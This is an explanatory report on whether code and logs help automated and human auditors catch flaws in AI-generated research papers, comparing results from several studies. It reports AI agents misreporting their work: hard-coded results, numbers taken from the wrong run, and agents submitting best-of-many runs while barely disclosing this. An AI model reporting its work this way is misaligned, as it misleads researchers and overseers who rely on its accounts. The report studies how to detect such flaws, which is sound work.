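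Panel members also had to make at least five online searches before judging novelty, which they were told was the most important quality. The team found that SAR was worse at finding related work and gave higher novelty scores as a result. The panel could therefore have scored papers lower for reasons unrelated to their code or logs, but the team attributes SAR's overrating to its inability to inspect the files.

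Some weaknesses were visible in the manuscript. One of Codex's papers has "12-Item Executable Pilot" in its title, and a reviewer could object that twelve items is a small benchmark without seeing the files. SAR scored that paper 6.30, and the panel gave it 4.67. Another Codex paper tested one model on one small image collection, which the team cites as an example of overly narrow experiments. The panel scored it a full point lower than SAR did, a much larger drop than for the compiler paper with the false benchmark count.

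If mismatches caused the drop in scores, agents whose papers had more mismatches should have had larger drops. Codex fits this pattern, with the fewest mismatches and the smallest drop. Claude Code and Kimi Code don't fit it well, since their scores fell by almost the same amount even though their headline mismatch rates were 31 percent and 77 percent, respectively. Their similar drops are less surprising under the broader count, in which 72 percent of Claude Code's papers and all of Kimi Code's had at least one mismatch.

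SAR may also have picked up some of Kimi Code's problems from the text. By the team's keyword count, its reviews raised inconsistent results 54 times for Kimi Code and 17 times for Codex. If those problems had already lowered Kimi Code's scores, seeing the files would lower them less. Averages from only three agents aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Opposite trends for CPU and GPU topics

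Five of the topics, including compilers and operating systems, needed only an ordinary processor (CPU). The other eight, including computer vision and language processing, used a graphics processor (GPU). SAR and the panel rated different groups higher.

| Average score | SAR, CPU topics | SAR, GPU topics | Panel, CPU topics | Panel, GPU topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.49 | 5.42 | 4.76 | 4.50 |
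| Codex | 4.55 | 5.16 | 4.53 | 4.50 |
| Kimi Code | 4.12 | 4.32 | 3.69 | 3.19 |

SAR preferred the GPU papers from Codex and Kimi Code, whereas the panel gave all three agents higher averages on CPU topics. According to the team, this is because GPU topics belong to well-established fields, where agents can easily produce a polished paper with familiar comparisons, but the experiments are harder to run. Software faults, memory limits and unstable training cause incomplete runs and wrong numbers, which reviewers discover when they open the files.

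The explanation is plausible for Kimi Code, but the numbers for Codex don't support it. The panel gave Codex's CPU and GPU papers practically the same score, so the contrast comes from SAR, which scored the GPU papers 0.61 points higher. The researchers also found departures from the experimental plan, such as a missing comparison, in fewer of Codex's GPU projects (13 percent) than its CPU projects (33 percent). They don't give separate CPU and GPU rates for results and setting mismatches, which would test the explanation more directly.

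Most of the differences are also small relative to the noise. Based on the standard errors on the project page, the only difference more than two standard errors from zero is SAR's higher scoring of Codex's GPU papers. The opposite trends justify further investigation, but they are weak evidence that the files changed the reviewers' judgments.

### Adding reviews by the same panel without the files

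The missing arm is the same three agents reviewing the same papers without the files. With it, the drop for each group of papers would split into two parts:

SAR − panel with files = (SAR − panel without files) + (panel without files − panel with files)

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the reviewers and instructions, and the second measures the effect of access to the files. If the panel had given Claude Code's papers an average of 4.80 from the manuscripts alone, the change of reviewers and instructions would account for 0.65 points of the 0.85-point drop, and access to the files would account for 0.20. If the panel had given them 5.45, access to the files would account for the whole drop.

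The instructions would first need a "cannot tell" option for reviewers without the files, and choosing it shouldn't affect the overall score. At present they tell reviewers to treat missing source code as a major integrity concern and to score it at 4 or below. A reviewer given only the manuscript might mark every paper down for this, much as the restricted versions of MechEvalAgent did, and the files would then appear to raise scores.

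Since the team released the papers, files, reviews and inspection results, other researchers could run the missing arm with another 351 reviews. They could also compare papers from the same agent in the existing data. If scores fell much more between SAR and the panel for Claude Code's 28 papers with mismatches than for its other 11, that would be better evidence than the whole-agent averages that the files mattered.

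### Agents4Science reviewed the papers and audited the code separately

Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and reviewers, produced a larger collection of reviews and code checks. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the highest average scores, without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

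All three AI reviewers had the same instructions, yet GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini gave 4.23. The choice of model alone caused this gap of almost two points, on a shorter scale than ResearchArena's. This makes it more plausible that changing reviewers could have caused much of ResearchArena's drop.

The organisers describe reviews of the manuscripts and don't mention giving reviewers the code. The reviewers did catch contradictions within papers, such as a statistic whose value differed between the text and a table. But they could also be badly wrong. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the authors had not finished the experiments or had reported only the favourable ones. The code and result files might have shown which suspicion was right.

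The conference did examine code, but as a separate exercise. The public table in Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* has columns for the AI and human review scores and for the result of an "agentic audit" of the submitted code, with links to full reports where available. In three of these reports, the auditor was Claude Code. It checked:

- whether the code was complete;
- whether the program calculated its results or had them written in by hand;
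- whether the code matched the method in the paper;
- the quality of the code and whether it appeared to work;
- whether others could obtain the software and services needed to run it.

The audits depended heavily on which files came with each submission. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157, the auditor traced the paper's main counts, including 7,271 conversation turns, to matching output tables, but found no code behind another key figure of 17.2 percent. The auditor rated the submission "medium-high concern". In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197, the auditor found that the program matched the method closely, but the folder labelled as raw data contained only lists of files. The auditor couldn't check the reported numbers and rated the submission "medium risk".

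Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 rates it "high risk", mainly because the authors had stored all their results on an outside website. The auditor also listed as a critical problem that the code called for "gpt-5" and other models that it said didn't exist, although GPT-5 did exist and was one of the conference's reviewers. The auditor dated its report on submission 157 to October 2024, even though it cites project history from July and August 2025.

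A high risk rating therefore doesn't mean the auditor found a flaw in the research. Submissions 197 and 284 both lacked their results and depended on a paid AI service, but they received different ratings. The auditor judged all three projects by reading the files, without running the experiments.

No one appears to have published a comparison of the audits with the review scores, and Bianchi and colleagues don't mention the audits in their account of the conference. Anyone could use the public table to check whether papers with worse audits also received lower scores, but they would first need to separate missing files from actual conflicts between paper and code, and correct mistakes like the one about GPT-5. This comparison would show only how well manuscript scores predict what an auditor finds in the code. To measure how much the audit findings change a reviewer's judgement, the organisers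 could give the audit reports to the original AI reviewers and ask them to rescore the papers, alongside a control group that rescored them without the reports.

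## Which kinds of flaw become easier to find?

The audit by Luo and colleagues shows which flaws code and logs helped to expose, because their auditor looked for one pitfall at a time. Access to these files improved detection of data leakage the most. Detection of post-hoc selection bias and poor benchmark choices improved less than half as much. The reviews from ResearchArena and Agents4Science can't show differences between flaws, because they score each paper as a whole.

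The table shows the 2025 preprint's results for auditing with the paper alone (left of each arrow) and with the paper, code and logs (right). TPR − FPR averages 0 for an auditor that flags papers at random, however many it flags, and is 100 for one that makes no mistakes.

| Pitfall | Accuracy (%) | TPR (%) | FPR (%) | TPR − FPR (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5 → 80.0 | 47 → 83 | 56 → 22 | −9 → 61 | 70 |
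| Metric misuse | 49.0 → 73.5 | 42 → 76 | 44 → 29 | −2 → 47 | 49 |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5 → 70.0 | 32 → 67 | 25 → 27 | 7 → 40 | 33 |
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5 → 72.5 | 67 → 87 | 52 → 42 | 15 → 45 | 30 |

Luo and colleagues published the study in *PNAS* in October 2026, reporting a larger overall improvement than in the preprint. Accuracy rose from 53.7 to 81.5 percent, compared with a rise from 51.4 to 74.0 percent in the preprint.

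Each gain in the table has a standard error of about 9 points, assuming the verdicts were independent. The gain for leakage is therefore clearly larger than the gains for post-hoc selection and benchmark selection, but its lead over metric misuse could be chance. The 3-point difference between post-hoc selection and benchmark selection is too small to distinguish from chance.

With access to the code and logs, the auditor's true positive rate rose by 36 points for leakage, 35 for post-hoc selection and 34 for metric misuse. The overall gains differ because the false positive rate, the share of sound papers wrongly flagged, fell by 34 points for leakage and 15 for metric misuse but rose by 2 for post-hoc selection.

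### What the auditor could look up

A leak can be a single line of code. In the leaf project, `train = train_photos + test_photos` would merge the test set into the training set, and Luo and colleagues planted their leaks in much this way. Code can also give the auditor good reason to answer that there is no leak, for example if the program opens the test folder only in its last step. With the paper alone, the auditor had just a description of the split, and it flagged 56 of the 100 sound projects.

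An auditor has to compare the log with the paper to detect metric misuse. Luo and colleagues ran a simple program of their own on the symbol puzzle, using test data in which they had mislabelled some of the most colourful sequences. It scored 66.6 percent on shape-weighted accuracy and 61.6 percent on colour-weighted accuracy. A paper that reported only the higher score would look complete, but the log would contain both.

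Both arms received the task description, which named the two measures, so even the manuscript-only auditor could have noticed that one was missing. But it couldn't tell whether the system had calculated the lower score and dropped it, or had never calculated it.

Logs can also show whether a system made a choice before or after seeing its results. Agent Laboratory reported only shape-weighted accuracy, and its records showed that it had chosen that measure while planning, before it had any results. The choice was arbitrary, but it can't have been a reaction to the scores.

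A benchmark choice is partly visible in the paper because the paper names its datasets. An auditor with the list of available datasets and their previous best scores could see whether the paper had used the easy ones. This probably explains why TPR − FPR without the files was already 15 points, the highest of any pitfall.

The log can show why the system made a choice. A paper might say that the system picked four datasets for their variety, while the log records that it took the first four on the list. But whether a choice is inappropriate is partly a matter of opinion, whatever the files contain. Even with full access, the auditor flagged 42 of the 100 sound projects.

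These links between a flaw and a particular file are inferred, because no arm had only the code or only the logs. The preprint's introduction states that logs help detect benchmark selection, metric misuse and post-hoc selection, and that code improves detection further, but the preprint doesn't report separate results for logs and code.

### Why post-hoc selection gained less

Logs can reveal post-hoc selection, since they might contain five runs when the paper reports only one. Luo and colleagues write that the bias "becomes evident" when an auditor compares the reported findings with everything in the logs. Their auditor still missed 33 of the 100 flawed projects, even though it had every configuration the system had tried.

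One likely reason is that a list of runs doesn't show which score decided the winner. Suppose variant 4 in the leaf project had come first on both the validation and the test photographs. A system that chose properly, by validation score, would report variant 4 and produce the same result files as a system that chose by test score. Only the selection code or a note in the trajectory could show which score the system used. The candidates in Luo and colleagues' selection experiment ranked this way before the team inverted the test scores.

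The auditor's instructions may not have suited the flaw either. Three of the four rules concern a test score well above the training and validation scores, or a paper that hides poor training and validation scores. But picking the best of several similar variants may inflate the test score by only about a point, as in the leaf project, which is too little to stand out. The remaining rule is to check whether the logs contain several runs of which the paper reports only the one with the best test score. A sound project can match that description if the run that did best on validation also did best on the test. This would help explain why false alarms didn't fall. The prompt's final question, which was mistakenly about data leakage, may have lowered detection as well.

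Research by people raises the same difficulty. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse published empirical papers under many defensible sets of choices. In one paper, the published way of constructing the sample was the only one of those tried that gave a result significant at the usual 5 percent level. In another case, the published paper omitted a test from an earlier public version, and the test showed no significant effect when the team reproduced it. The study treats both patterns as informative but not as proof of selective reporting, because the researchers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, or may have changed the analysis during review.

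### How much of the ranking comes from the planting

The gains are largest for leakage and metric misuse, the two pitfalls for which Luo and colleagues say they planted cases. The average gain is 59.5 points for these two pitfalls and 31.5 for the other two.

More than half of that difference arises because the auditor did worse on leakage and metric misuse than on the other flaws when it had only the paper. Its TPR − FPR averaged −5.5 points for those two and 11 points for the others, which accounts for 16.5 of the 28 points. The remaining 11.5 points arise because it did better on those two when it also had the files, averaging 54 points against 42.5 for the others. The planted leaks probably left no sign in the papers, in which case the manuscript-only auditor could only guess.

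Its −9 for leakage would then be due to chance, since guessing scores 0 on average. From a baseline of 0, the gain would have been 61 points instead of 70. It could have been smaller still if the leaks had shown in the papers' scores.

The planted leak was also crude, since the test set was included in the training data. Luo and colleagues note that leakage can occur whenever information from the evaluation data influences how a model is built or tuned. Miyai and colleagues described an image-classification program in which batch statistics revealed the answer, which would have been much harder to recognise in the code. An auditor who catches 83 percent of cases where the test set was merged into the training data may catch far fewer leaks of that kind.

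The ranking therefore applies more to these test cases than to the four pitfalls in general. When the auditor had the files, it did about equally well on metric misuse, benchmark selection and post-hoc selection, and somewhat better on leakage.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

AI-generated papers have many flaws outside the four pitfalls, including numbers that are real but belong to a different result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied these flaws in papers from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. GPT-6 Astra, with access to each agent's working folder, judged all 135 submissions four times and passed only 21 on research integrity.

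The judge's reasons mostly concerned mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. In a typical case, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training but the logs recorded 320. The judge gave failing verdicts 52 percent of the time on criteria that compare the paper with the code, 38 percent of the time on criteria that trace numbers to recorded outputs, and only 1 percent of the time on hard-coded values.

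The judge marked only 5 percent of the criteria on selective reporting as failed, but that low rate may reflect how hard selective reporting is to establish as much as how often it happens. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study from the research group Epoch AI, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts showed that they were aware of it.

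To find out what was wrong with the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 of them by hand, from 18 submissions. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

| Label | Meaning | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
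| Not found | The available files don't support the value | 6 |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues oversampled numbers that their automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81 percent of unsupported numbers had a wrong source. Their other published rates imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results lacked proper support.

One paper reported the baseline's fidelity, 0.9992, as that of its proposed method. Another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. A third gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the cost of a quantum circuit, but the only match for that number was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The leaf project's paper would have the same flaw if it gave 87.4 percent as the score of variant 2, because the result files list that number for variant 5.

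An auditor who only searches the files for the number will therefore miss the error. In the labelled samples, this kind of search accepted between 87 and 95 percent of the unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many values that almost any number turns up somewhere. One folder from *Into the Unknown* holds the logs of 60 training runs, and its audit subfolder has another 141 entries.

A rough calculation shows how easily a match can arise by chance. A percentage with one decimal place has about 1,000 possible values. If the files contained 3,000 unrelated percentages spread evenly over that range, the probability that at least one matched would be

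1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.95.

As a test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues added 7 to the last decimal place of reported numbers, and 88 percent of the resulting wrong values still matched something in the files.

Their checker also compares the words around a number with the label of each matching entry. If C is the set of words near the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file path, the score is

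|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

The numerator counts the words they share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels. The checker certifies a number if its best match scores at least 0.12 and exceeds the scores of ten nearby false values. In one paper, an encoder's reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries. The best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number.

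The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were traceable. It did not certify about half of the traceable numbers in the sample, so it works better for confirming numbers than for finding wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5, given the three best-matching entries for each number, recognised 95 percent of the traceable ones. But even with these entries, it accepted 19 of the 47 numbers with a wrong source.

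These figures come from a single benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94 percent of the 48 results they both labelled, after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. The 81 percent figure also covers only numbers. *Into the Unknown* attributes most integrity failures to numbers that contradict the record or to work the agents claimed but never did, and a table of numbers may not reveal the missing work.

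Nobody labelled the same numbers from the papers alone, so the study doesn't measure how much the files help. Without the files, a reader could catch a misattributed number only if it were implausible or conflicted with something else in the paper, so a reader would probably have missed the multiplier of 1.57.

### Why omissions are hard to see in the text

In Litvak's test, the seven planted errors that no system caught were all omissions. Some omissions are impossible to detect from the text. The leaf system tried five variants, but it could have written exactly the same paper if it had tried only variant 4.

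Other omissions leave a gap that an experienced reader might notice, such as a missing explanation of how the researchers calculated their main outcome. Language models seem to be particularly bad at noticing such gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with some content removed, and asked what was missing. The models did poorly, especially when there were fewer omissions, but they did much better when placeholders marked the missing content. The study suggests that attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of its input, has trouble with gaps because a gap contains nothing to attend to.

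A reviewer has no original to compare the paper with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examined this harder situation in medicine, using clinical notes that left out important facts. In one example, a model judging the whole note passed it despite the missing fact, while a procedure that checked each fact separately found the omission. The study also cites an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be specific to language models.

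Logs and result files could help in a similar way to the placeholders. Each of the five runs in the leaf project has its own entry, so an auditor can check whether the paper mentions each one instead of asking more broadly what is missing. This works less well when the missing sentence doesn't correspond to a single entry. For example, an auditor might have to compare several runs before noticing that a paper lacks a warning about reused data.

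### Which file exposes which flaw

Many claims about which file exposes a flaw come from studies that gave every reviewer the files. Tang and colleagues, for example, had human reviewers check FARS papers against the code, logs and raw outputs. The reviewers found methods that didn't match the code, numbers they couldn't trace and references to works that don't exist. Tang and colleagues argue that evaluating the text alone would miss such failures, but they didn't test this with a group that saw only the manuscript. Their argument is weakest for the references, which anyone can check against a database, and stronger for the methods, since a program can reproduce every number in a paper while using a different method from the one described.

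In the table below, "measured" means an experiment compared auditors with and without the files. For the four pitfalls, the measurement covers code and logs together, so which particular file helps is an inference. The result for altered claims comes from *DiscoveryAgent*.

| Flaw | Where the evidence is | Measured or argued? |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Code that splits the data, with the log to confirm what ran | Measured |
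| Metric misuse | Log containing the unreported metric | Measured |
| Post-hoc selection bias | Logs of every run, plus the selection code or trajectory for the reason | Measured, except for the trajectory's role |
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | The paper itself, plus the log of the selection stage | Measured |
| Claim altered to look better | The system's record of its results | Measured |
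| Misattributed number | Result file that labels each value clearly | Argued |
| Method that doesn't match the code | Code, with the log to confirm what ran | Argued |
| Omitted caveat | Logs and result files, possibly spread over several runs | Argued |
| Nonexistent reference | Bibliography and a scholarly database | No artifact needed |

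## Does access to the files reduce false alarms or add to them?

Code and logs can show that a project is sound, but they also contain many more things that might look wrong. In the 2025 preprint by Luo and colleagues, access to the files cut the overall false positive rate from 44.3 to 30.0 percent, although the rate for post-hoc selection bias rose slightly, from 25 to 27 percent.

### What a flag is worth when flaws are rarer

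Half the papers in that test were flawed. The next table applies the same rates to 1,000 papers, of which only 100 have the flaw.

| Out of 1,000 papers, 100 of them flawed | Paper alone | Paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 47 | 78 |
| Sound papers flagged | 399 | 270 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10.5% | 22.5% |

When auditors see only the paper, a paper they flag is hardly more likely to be flawed than one picked at random. Access to the code and logs roughly doubles the share of flags that are correct, but more than three in four flags are still wrong.

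The calculation for any other share of flawed papers is

odds that a flagged paper is flawed = (flawed papers / sound papers) × (TPR / FPR).

The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is 1.06 with the paper alone and 2.61 with the files. Even with the files, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 28 percent of the papers have the flaw. For post-hoc selection, the ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.48 because the true positive rate doubled while the false positive rate barely changed. The files therefore made those flags more reliable too, but did not reduce the number of false alarms.

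The share of flawed papers varies widely between sources. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) used a coding agent to check the results in 144 AI-generated papers against their code. It counts any mismatch as a fabrication, whether or not it was deliberate. The agent reported at least one mismatch in 10 percent of the papers from FARS, 59 percent of the accepted Agents4Science papers and 81.5 percent of a sample of rejected ones. These mismatches are not the four pitfalls, but the range is useful for illustration. If 81.5 percent of papers had a pitfall, 92 percent of the 2025 auditor's flags would be right with the files, and 82 percent without them. Without the files, the auditor's flags would therefore be right about as often as flags assigned at random.

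High scores on balanced sets need the same adjustment. The best F1 in *DiscoveryAgent*, 0.965, came from sets in which half the claims were false. If only a tenth were false and the error rates stayed the same, between 60 and 100 percent of flags would be correct, depending on how many of the errors were false alarms.

### False alarms per paper and per flag

Evaluations of tools that write several criticisms of each paper often report the share of criticisms that are wrong, which differs from the share of sound papers flagged. Zubeldia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review 15 unaltered machine learning papers, working from the manuscripts. With a short prompt, it raised 131 flags, of which a panel judged 12 clearly false. With long instructions, it raised 69, of which 9 were clearly false. False alarms fell by a quarter, but their share of all flags rose from 9 to 13 percent.

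An agent with few false alarms per flag can still miss many flaws. In a check on 30 papers, Chen and colleagues had pairs of human experts examine every mismatch that two coding agents reported. The experts confirmed 142 of Claude Code's 144 reports (98.6 percent) and 270 of Codex's 337 (80.1 percent). Codex raised far more false alarms but also found nearly twice as many confirmed mismatches. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code caught at most 53 percent of the mismatches in those papers. The experts examined only what the agents reported, so the number of mismatches that both agents missed is unknown.

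Having only some of the files can create false alarms. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a tool that searches scientific Python code for methodological mistakes. On code from published papers, a language model judged 85 of the tool's 137 reports valid, 45 invalid and 7 uncertain. Only 11 percent of the reports about model training were valid. Limiting the search to files that contained a complete machine learning pipeline removed many of the false alarms. A fragment can look wrong because the code that makes it right is in another file. In the leaf project, a script that loads all 10,000 photographs might look like a leak to an auditor who never opened the script that splits them.

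### Ninety-six repositories with natural flaws

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) compared three auditors that all had the paper and its repository, the folder of code and related files. Shen, Wu and colleagues built one of them, ReAgent, to check whether a repository supports the claims in its paper. No auditor had only the paper, so the study can't measure what access adds, but it shows how much false alarms can vary among auditors with the same access.

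The projects came from a system described in *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026). Its agents take a machine learning paper with public code, get the code running, and modify the method until it beats the paper's reported score. A supervising agent is supposed to block invalid gains, such as those from leaked test data. The documents that Shen and colleagues audited are therefore reports on improving existing methods, rather than papers that an AI scientist system developed from its own idea.

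AutoSOTA's developers released 188 repositories. Shen and colleagues excluded 92 as unverifiable: 3 had no report, 10 had no code, and 79 lacked a dataset or a checkpoint (a file of trained model weights). Because they didn't count missing files as evidence of a flaw, they avoided the mistake of MechEvalAgent's restricted versions, which failed work they couldn't check. But excluding these repositories also means that the results apply only to the better-documented half of the collection.

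To label the remaining 96 repositories, three Claude models each searched them for possible inconsistencies, and three of the researchers checked every candidate against the code and settings. The researchers resolved disagreements by discussion and also inspected the repositories in which the models had found nothing. They labelled 28 repositories as having at least one static inconsistency, meaning one a reader can find without running the code. The most common were code that differed substantially from the described method (10 cases) and data leakage (7 cases).

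The labels are probably better than a language model's verdicts alone, but they are imperfect. The counts for the study's seven categories of inconsistency add up to only 27, so at least one of the 28 repositories must have been labeled for an issue from a leftover group, which includes missing software dependencies and exposed passwords. If the Claude models and the researchers all overlooked an inconsistency, a correct flag would be counted as a false alarm.

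### Ninety-four flags

Shen and colleagues compared their auditor with two baselines, Codex and an adaptation of the 2025 auditing method. All three ran on GPT-5.4. The adapted method had 100 percent recall but only 31.25 percent accuracy.

The counts can be calculated from these percentages. Recall of 100 percent means that the method flagged all 28 inconsistent repositories. Accuracy of 31.25 percent means that 30 of its 96 verdicts were correct, so it cleared only two of the 68 sound repositories and wrongly flagged the other 66, for a total of 94 flags. These counts give an F1 of 56 / (56 + 66), or 0.459, which matches the published figure. The same steps give the counts for Codex and ReAgent.

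| Auditor | Inconsistent repositories flagged, out of 28 | Sound repositories flagged, out of 68 | Total flags | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted 2025 method | 28 | 66 | 94 | 97% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 66 | 69% | 29% | 0.40 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 39 | 24% | 59% | 0.69 |
| Flags everything | 28 | 68 | 96 | 100% | 29% | 0.45 |

The adapted method performed almost the same as flagging every repository without reading it. Codex flagged 68 percent of the inconsistent repositories and 69 percent of the sound ones, so its verdicts did not help distinguish the two groups either. Flagging nothing would have been more accurate than either method, with correct verdicts on 68 of the 96 repositories, or 71 percent. ReAgent gave correct verdicts on 75 of the 96.

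The 97 percent false positive rate is weak evidence about the original 2025 method, which had a rate of 30 percent with the files. Luo and colleagues wrote their prompts for four specific pitfalls, and only one of these, data leakage, is among the seven categories in the new study. The new study could also count a correct objection as a false alarm if the problem fell outside those categories. AutoSOTA's agents keep changing a method until its score beats a target, so an auditor looking for post-hoc selection might reasonably suspect it in nearly every repository.

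The scoring also made false alarms more likely, because a single reported issue of any kind flagged the whole repository. The researchers who adapted the method had also built its competitor, so they had less reason to tune the adapted method well. Codex's result is harder to dismiss, because Codex received the same task description, files and working environment as ReAgent.

### Matching each claim to its code

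ReAgent first turns the paper's claims into structured records, which Shen and colleagues call claim contracts. Each one lists the type of claim, the parts of the method involved, the dataset, metric, settings and reported result, and where the result appears in the paper. For the leaf project, one contract might record that variant 4, trained on 8,000 photographs, gets 89.0 percent of 1,000 test photographs right.

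The system then reads the instructions, configuration files and main scripts to learn how the project runs, before reading the code relevant to the claims. It links each contract to the modules, data and settings that should implement it. A reviewing agent decides whether the code supports the claim. If only a run could settle the question, the agent writes instructions for that run.

This procedure probably reduces false alarms because each objection has to concern a particular claim and a particular piece of code, so the auditor has no reason to flag an oddity that contradicts nothing in the paper. But Shen and colleagues report no test of ReAgent with individual steps removed, so any reduction could come from the contracts, the order of reading or simply better prompts. The sample is also small. With 16 false alarms among 68 sound repositories, the 95 percent confidence interval for the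 false positive rate runs from about 15 to 35 percent.

These false alarm counts come from the stage that runs no code. In the next stage, a second agent installs the software, obtains the data and runs the experiments. It may repair a file path or a software setting but not the method. ReAgent then labels each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. It correctly judged whether a run supported the reported results for 87 of the 96 repositories, compared with 76 for Codex.

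Two cases show how the way an auditor runs the code can prevent or cause false alarms:

- One report gave a final score of 99.42 after twelve rounds of improvement. Codex ran a simplified version of the experiment to save computing time and concluded that the improvement was unverifiable. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42.
- Another report gave an image quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model turned out to be a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the process. It labelled the result as blocked instead of mismatched.

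An auditor that compared only the two numbers in the second case would have accused a project whose code and description agreed.

### Why reproducing the numbers is not enough

Of the 96 repositories, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but in eight of those 33 the code did not match the paper's description of it. An auditor that only ran the code would have missed the problem in all eight. ReAgent's reading stage caught it in seven.

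Rerunning a program can confirm a reported number without showing that the program uses the method the paper describes. One report attributed a drop in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to a particular way of adding features to the data, but the code added them in a different way. Rerunning that code could reproduce the 0.1539 without testing the method in the report. Hard-coded results, like those in Kimi Code's computer vision paper, are an extreme case, because a rerun would return roughly the published numbers.

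In this collection, reproducing a paper's numbers was only weak evidence that the paper described its code correctly. Eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their numbers had a static inconsistency (24 percent), compared with 20 of the 63 that didn't reproduce them (32 percent), a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Reading the stored files can also expose most false numbers without a rerun. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the 206 cases in which their tool flagged a reported result as wrong. The model classified 86 percent as conflicts with existing logs or other saved files and only 10 percent as conflicts with a new run. The tool reads the files before it runs anything, so this count favours the saved files.

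### Flags on correct scientific code

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, November 2026) reports a set of preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before the experiments called any model. An AI agent running on Claude designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction. The main auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, checked programs written by a small Claude model.

The programs came from SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems from 16 scientific fields into steps and supplies numerical tests written by scientists. A program counted as correct if it passed its step's tests, which the auditor never saw. The auditor read each of 81 faulty and 150 correct programs eight times, and a single serious objection in any reading flagged the program.

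| Task given to the auditor | Readings | Faulty programs flagged (95% interval) | Correct programs flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole research problem | 8 | 87.7% (72.7 to 98.6) | 68.7% (56.6 to 79.7) |
| The single step | 8 | 72.8% (59.3 to 87.3) | 36.0% (26.4 to 45.6) |
| The single step | 1 | 61.7% (47.9 to 75.9) | 19.8% (12.9 to 27.2) |

Each program was supposed to solve only one step of a problem, but the original task text opened with the whole problem. The auditor objected to some correct programs because they left the rest unsolved. After Dong reworded the task around the step, false alarms on the same programs fell by 32.7 percentage points (interval 22.4 to 42.8). That is more than twice the 14-point fall that Luo and colleagues measured when they supplied the files.

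Reading the code eight times instead of once raised the detection rate by 11 percentage points, but it raised the rate of false alarms on correct programs by 16. If one program in ten were faulty, about 26 percent of flags would be right after one reading and 18 percent after eight. A single objection is therefore not decisive when an audit with access to the files is run several times.

### Consistent fabrications and clean items with real defects

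In another study, Dong built a small project around each of 74 correct programs, with input data, a log, a results file and a one-paragraph report. Every project had a clean version and a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty versions, the files disagreed, for example because the report reversed the sign of a result. The other 25 were fabrications in which the log, results file and report all gave the same false number.

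A program that didn't use a language model checked whether each number in the report matched its source in the files. It caught all 49 disagreements and raised no false alarms, but missed all 25 fabrications. The language model, after four readings, caught 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags rested on faulty calculations, so 21 were sound.

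The model also flagged 12 of the 74 clean versions, an apparent false positive rate of 16 percent. A reading of all 12 showed that eight of the flags were correct, because Dong's construction of the clean versions had introduced real defects, such as a wrong unit label and a statement that the program had read its inputs from a file when it hadn't. The other four flags were mistaken, which would put the rate at about 5 percent.

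The choice of model can affect false alarms as much as access to the files does. In a study of scientific datasets, Terra flagged 4 of 140 clean tables, while the small Claude model flagged 67. At least 48 of those 67 flags included a false statement about the table, such as a wrong row count.

These estimates are rough. The intervals in the table are wide because the programs come from a limited number of problems (53 for the correct ones), and the intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark. Dong cites an expert audit which found that some SciCode tests reject correct solutions, so part of the detection rate may come from flags on sound code. The study also didn't establish how many flags on "correct" programs pointed to real defects that the tests had missed. Models alone judged whether flags were sound, including in the eight-to-four split. The projects were also so small that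 the auditor could often recalculate a result by hand, which it could not do for a neural network trained on 8,000 photographs.
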